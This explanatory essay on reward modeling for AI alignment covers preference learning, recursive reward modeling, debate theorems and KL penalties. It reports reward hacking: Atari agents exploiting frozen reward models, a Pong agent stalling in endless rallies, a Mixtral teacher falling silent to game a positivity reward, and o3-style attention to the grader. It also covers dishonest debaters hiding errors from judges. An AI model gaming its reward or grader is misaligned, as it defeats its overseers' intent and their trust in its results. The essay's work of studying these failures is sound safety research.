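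Varied training may particularly favor attention to what the grader rewards. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in only about 1% of training, while attention to the grader can be reinforced in all of it. Højmark and colleagues gave a similar reason to expect reward-seeking to grow in o3: tracking the grader works under almost any reward function. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training.

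This complicates the obvious remedy for the coin agent, putting the coin in many different places. Varied training removes narrow substitute goals like running right, and so narrows the reward-result gap. But an agent that pursued whatever its grader rewarded would show almost no gap while the reward model was the grader. If it came to believe that something else was grading it, its behavior could change even if the reward model did not.

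## Problems that came from neural-network experiments and complexity theory

Anyone who trains a neural network on human feedback has to consider how many rewards a person can give, a problem that researchers studying AIXI never faced because AIXI receives a reward at every step. The agenda's challenges about the amount and distribution of feedback, and most of its account of reward gaming, come from experiments in which networks learned to play video games and control simulated robots. Its recursive scheme for tasks that people can't judge unaided comes from computational complexity theory.

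### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the system that the agenda generalizes. While a policy network trains on a task, a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior. A person says which clip is better, or that the two are equally good or can't be compared. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy trains using the reward model's predictions as rewards.

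Since a comparison contains no number, the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> be the total predicted rewards in the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if clip 1 is ahead by 3, it is 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. People sometimes make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 95% to 91%.

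On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gave the algorithm little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

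In the most persuasive result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The task had no score to compare the result with. They could recognize a backflip, but it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for one.

In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so cheaper feedback would not have saved much. The agenda's question about the amount of feedback is whether this also holds for running a business rather than playing Pong.

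The system was also much simpler than the agenda's theory requires. In the Atari games, it predicted rewards from only the last four observations, whereas the agenda's existence proof requires a reward that can depend on the whole history. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network with memory could learn such a reward, but they didn't test one.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) published a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in the same month as the agenda. They gave the agent recordings of an expert playing before it began to learn from comparisons between clips, and used nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. In most runs, a program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip that earned more of the game's hidden score.

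The combined method beat pure imitation in seven games and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. The demonstrations helped most where exploration was difficult. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. A user can judge only what the agent does, and an agent that acts randomly produces few clips worth comparing. This problem is part of the agenda's challenge about feedback distribution.

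The researchers also took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, stopped training it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward model's scores for the agent's play rose dramatically while the agent's true score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reproduce one of the graphs showing this in the agenda as their example of reward gaming.

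The reward model had learned from clips of the old agent, so it was accurate about what the old agent did. Suppose it scores 999 of 1,000 ways of playing correctly and badly overrates the last one. A way of playing chosen at random would almost certainly be scored accurately, but an agent that searches for the highest score will tend to find the overrated one. Nobody can correct the error if the model is frozen. If the model is still training, clips of the exploit soon turn up among those sent for comparison, and the exploit loses its high score.

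Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that online feedback prevents it effectively in Atari games. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a person can correct a loophole only after noticing it, and most of the feedback came from a program that had access to the true score and could not be fooled. Feedback from human contractors produced clearly worse agents in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tried to encourage promising behavior, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, useless play.

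### Which approach answers which challenge

Leike and colleagues match each of their ten approaches to the challenges it might help with. Four of these approaches most directly concern training the reward model, and the two experiments provide some evidence about them.

| Approach | Challenges it addresses | Evidence by November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking | Agents exploited frozen reward models, but not for long when feedback continued |
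| Adversarial training | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap | Neither experiment tried it, though online feedback has a similar effect |
| Uncertainty estimates | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap | Asking about clips on which several reward models disagreed hurt on some tasks in 2017 and did no better than random choice in 2018 |
| Inductive bias | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap | Pretrained network layers and several other changes brought no significant improvement |

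Only online feedback had clear experimental support. Adversarial training came from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Training on such altered pictures was the best defense known. The agenda's version would train agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model and show them to the user. Leike and colleagues warn that this could require more labels than people can feasibly provide.

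Inductive bias matters because a reward model must predict rewards for situations that were not in its training data. Many networks' predictions continue in a straight line beyond that data. If such a network is trained on rooms with up to ten clean plates, where each plate adds 1 to the reward, it may predict a reward of 1,000 for a thousand plates, and a robot maximizing the predicted reward might fill the house with plates.

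The entry on uncertainty estimates oddly omits reward hacking. The agenda suggests that an agent could avoid risks, or defer to a person, when its reward model's estimates are uncertain. Doing so would also keep the agent away from many situations where loopholes are likely.

### Reward hacking without universal agents

Two years before the agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described many of the same problems in ordinary machine-learning terms. It argued that talk of superintelligent agents was unnecessary and often led to imprecise speculation. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office.

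"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five problems, and four reappear among the agenda's challenges. Scalable oversight, which means training with only a few careful evaluations, became "amount of feedback". Distributional shift became "feedback distribution", safe exploration became part of "unacceptable outcomes", and reward hacking kept its name. The agenda lists the fifth problem, side effects, as a specification problem.

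Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. This includes exploiting a badly written objective and interfering with the machinery that computes it. The agenda's term has the same scope. The agenda treats reward corruption, a term from 2017, as a synonym, but that term is a less close match. One cause Amodei and colleagues give is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may normally show how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. They also warned that a learned reward function may have absurdly high values for some of its many possible inputs, a problem Ibarz and colleagues later found.

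One defense they suggested was to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent could not influence it. They noted that this might create other vulnerabilities, and the experiments with frozen reward models showed that it did. A designer therefore has to choose between a reward model that keeps learning, which the agent may be able to influence, and a frozen one, whose loopholes are never fixed.

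Explaining distributional shift requires even less theory. A network trained on one set of situations may perform badly in others while remaining confident. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains an early version of reward modeling, in which a model learns from a few observed rewards to predict the missing ones. It also uses a standard argument about partially observable environments to show that some reward function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, although this function is often too complicated to use. The agenda has a similar existence proof.

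This is the best argument that the agenda owes less to the theory of universal agents than its citations suggest. Without that theory, four of the agenda's five challenges, and the case for online feedback, could still have come from this paper and the two experiments. The experimental papers barely mention universal agents, although Leike and Legg co-wrote both. The 2017 paper cites no work on them. The 2018 paper cites Everitt's thesis on reward hacking and an article on knowledge-seeking agents that Hutter co-wrote, but its method uses neither.

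The argument doesn't extend to reward tampering. Amodei and colleagues cite Dewey, Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and Hutter when they discuss agents that interfere with their own reward. They propose building delusion boxes into realistic simulations. They also suggest penalizing an agent for planning to replace its reward function, and refer to Hibbard and to Everitt's work on self-modification for similar ideas. So the account of tampering came partly from the theorists, even in the paper that did most to make AI safety a topic in practical machine learning.

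### Recursive reward modeling

A person can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, but not whether a new gene will damage an ecosystem. For tasks a person can't evaluate alone, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge alone. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on.

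In one of the agenda's examples, the user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. The assistants support the user's judgment, but the user still gives the feedback. *Confirmation bias* (2025) omits the user's role when it describes the scheme as one in which reward models provide feedback to other models.

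Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling a form of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the current model answer them, and the next model learns to give the combined answer directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline human judgment. Recursive reward modeling trains each agent on a learned reward instead of having it imitate answers.

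The mathematics comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The paper models the judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check a proposed answer, it can handle the class NP. For example, a round trip that visits every town exactly once can be very hard to find but is easy to check. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

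Leike and colleagues express the same idea with the logical symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"):

$$\text{ordinary reward modeling: } \exists x\; \varphi(x) \qquad\quad \text{one level of recursion: } \exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

Suppose *x* is a program, *y* is an input, and φ(*x*, *y*) means that the program gives the right output for that input. The user can check one input but not all of them. An assistant can handle the quantifier "for every *y*" by searching for an input on which the program fails. If even the best possible assistant finds none, the program is correct. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier.

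"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" draws two conclusions from its analogy with complexity theory. First, most experts believe that P and NP are different, which supports the assumption that evaluating is often easier than producing. Second, mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, so recursive reward modeling may cover a very wide range of tasks. Both conclusions depend on complexity theory much as the claim about Bayes-optimal agents depends on theorems about AIXI. But even if P and NP differ, so that some problems are harder to solve than to check, writing novels may not be one of them. The analogy also assumes perfect assistants. A real assistant may miss a bug in a program, and the user would then see the same report as for a correct program.

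### Whether errors accumulate

The agenda leaves open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. Leike and colleagues suggest that if the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by mathematical induction that the whole series of agents is aligned, by showing that each step preserves alignment.

Suppose each level adds errors in 2% of evaluations and also passes on errors from the level below. The error rate never exceeds 4% if each level passes on half of those errors, but it reaches 26% by the fifth level if each error causes 1.5 errors at the next level up.

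Most of the theoretical progress has been on debate, which is also recursive. The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who takes exponentially many. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check.

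With recursion, a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A debater who says it is prime can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, and the opponent knows this but can't tell which. Recursive reward modeling could fail in the same way, because ten honest assistants who each checked one range would all report finding nothing wrong.

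*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until a person can settle it. In the example, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of his estimates is far off.

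They prove that an honest Bob can compete with Alice using not much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors in the smaller claims, each with probability at most ε, make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, ρ is 10, so error rates of 1% can add up to 10%. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so the same error rates make the conclusion wrong with probability at most 4%.

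After *d* levels of recursion, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

With ρ = 4, this is 1/16 after one level and 1/256 after three. The smaller the payoff, the more accurate Bob's estimates must be to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one. The bound on the computation Bob needs grows with the square of that accuracy, so each extra level multiplies it by at least 16. Errors therefore need not overwhelm a recursive scheme, but the bound on the computation needed to control them grows exponentially with depth. The theorem covers debates over yes-or-no questions, not agents trained on learned rewards. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

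An answer assembled from correct parts can still be wrong. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies models that train on answers assembled from simpler problems, distinguishes errors caused by a wrong component from those that remain when every component is right. In its example, adding long numbers in blocks of digits gives a wrong answer if a carry between blocks is lost. The same concern underlies the agenda's requirement that the user divide up an evaluation without leaving anything out. The novel could still be dull even if the assistants all report correctly on its plot, grammar and characters.

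The judge's errors may be a bigger obstacle than the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down every step of a computation with about a million steps, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to locate that step and three more to check it, so 23 bits are enough to settle the question. This requires ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. A judge who is right on average isn't good enough, because a dishonest Bob can point to whichever step the judge is most likely to misjudge.

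### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Since 2018, researchers have measured the kind of collapse that Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari games in language models too. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. The study used a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the starting model's behavior. As training on the proxy moved the model further from its starting point, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. If the real reward after a distance *d* were 10*d* − *d*<sup>2</sup>, for example, training should stop at a distance of 5, where the reward peaks, and by 10 all the improvement would be gone. The o3 measurements by Højmark and colleagues also suggest that longer training can increase the danger.

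Whether an error in the feedback does lasting damage depends partly on how simple the error is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a user sometimes presses the wrong button, a reward model may still learn the user's real preference, because the mistakes follow no simple pattern. But if the user always prefers longer answers, right or wrong, the model will probably learn that simple rule, and more labels from the same user would only reinforce it.

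The same paper cites experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's faulty labels and became more accurate than the weaker model. Training the strong model on related unlabeled material improved its accuracy further. These results support the agenda's guess that agents would need less feedback if they already had concepts close to what users want.

### The limits of staying close to a base model

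The usual safeguard in language models is to penalize the model for moving too far from a base model, which has learned to predict human text. The agenda's ten approaches do not include this penalty. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly the amount of evidence an observer would gather, by watching the trained model, that it is not the base model. Doing something to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 adds about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence).

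Cohen and colleagues, who include Hutter and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that this safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the base model only imitates the people whom developers trust. If those people never do a certain thing but the base model gives it a probability of 0.5%, a trained model can do it 0.5% of the time without penalty, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

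Their main theorem treats the base model as an ideal Bayesian imitator ξ that considers every computable pattern of behavior and favors simple ones, much as AIXI does with environments. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, *U* the agent's objective and *h* the history when *E* occurs. For any value *v* below the best achievable, there is a policy π that does better than *v* and whose divergence from the imitator satisfies

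$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\log 2}$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program that computes or describes something, and *d* is a small constant. The proof goes as follows:

1. For every pattern of human behavior that the imitator considers, there is another that is identical until *E* happens and then pursues the objective as well as possible. Its program is only slightly longer.
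2. Since *E* has never happened, no data can distinguish the two patterns. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight.
3. An agent can wait for *E* and then follow the second pattern. It pays once, about 14 nats, for doing something so improbable. From then on the imitator expects it to continue, so further steps cost little.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same device, because there too the evidence cannot distinguish between hypotheses whose predictions have matched so far. More training data barely helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

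They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model that is old by 2026 standards. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive the reply sounded. It had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. Twenty empty replies, for example, earn 10, while four delighted ones earn at most 4. The teacher used much of its budget to fall silent, and staying silent then used little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it learned the same behavior less reliably. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred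 the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

Even a budget of 10 nats allowed the teacher to keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, though Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who does this. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, so the total budget matters rather than the budget per word.

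The experiment supports the claim that a trained model can switch, with little penalty, to simple behavior that people would not show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the teacher was far from an ideal planner. The theorem also concerns behavior that is simple to describe because it maximizes reward, whereas silence was simple regardless of reward.

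Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no agent with a finite budget can take it. When the models disagree, some probability is left over, which the agent uses to ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. This method uses uncertainty against reward hacking, a pairing the agenda's list leaves out. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and an agent limited to what people might do achieves less than it otherwise could.
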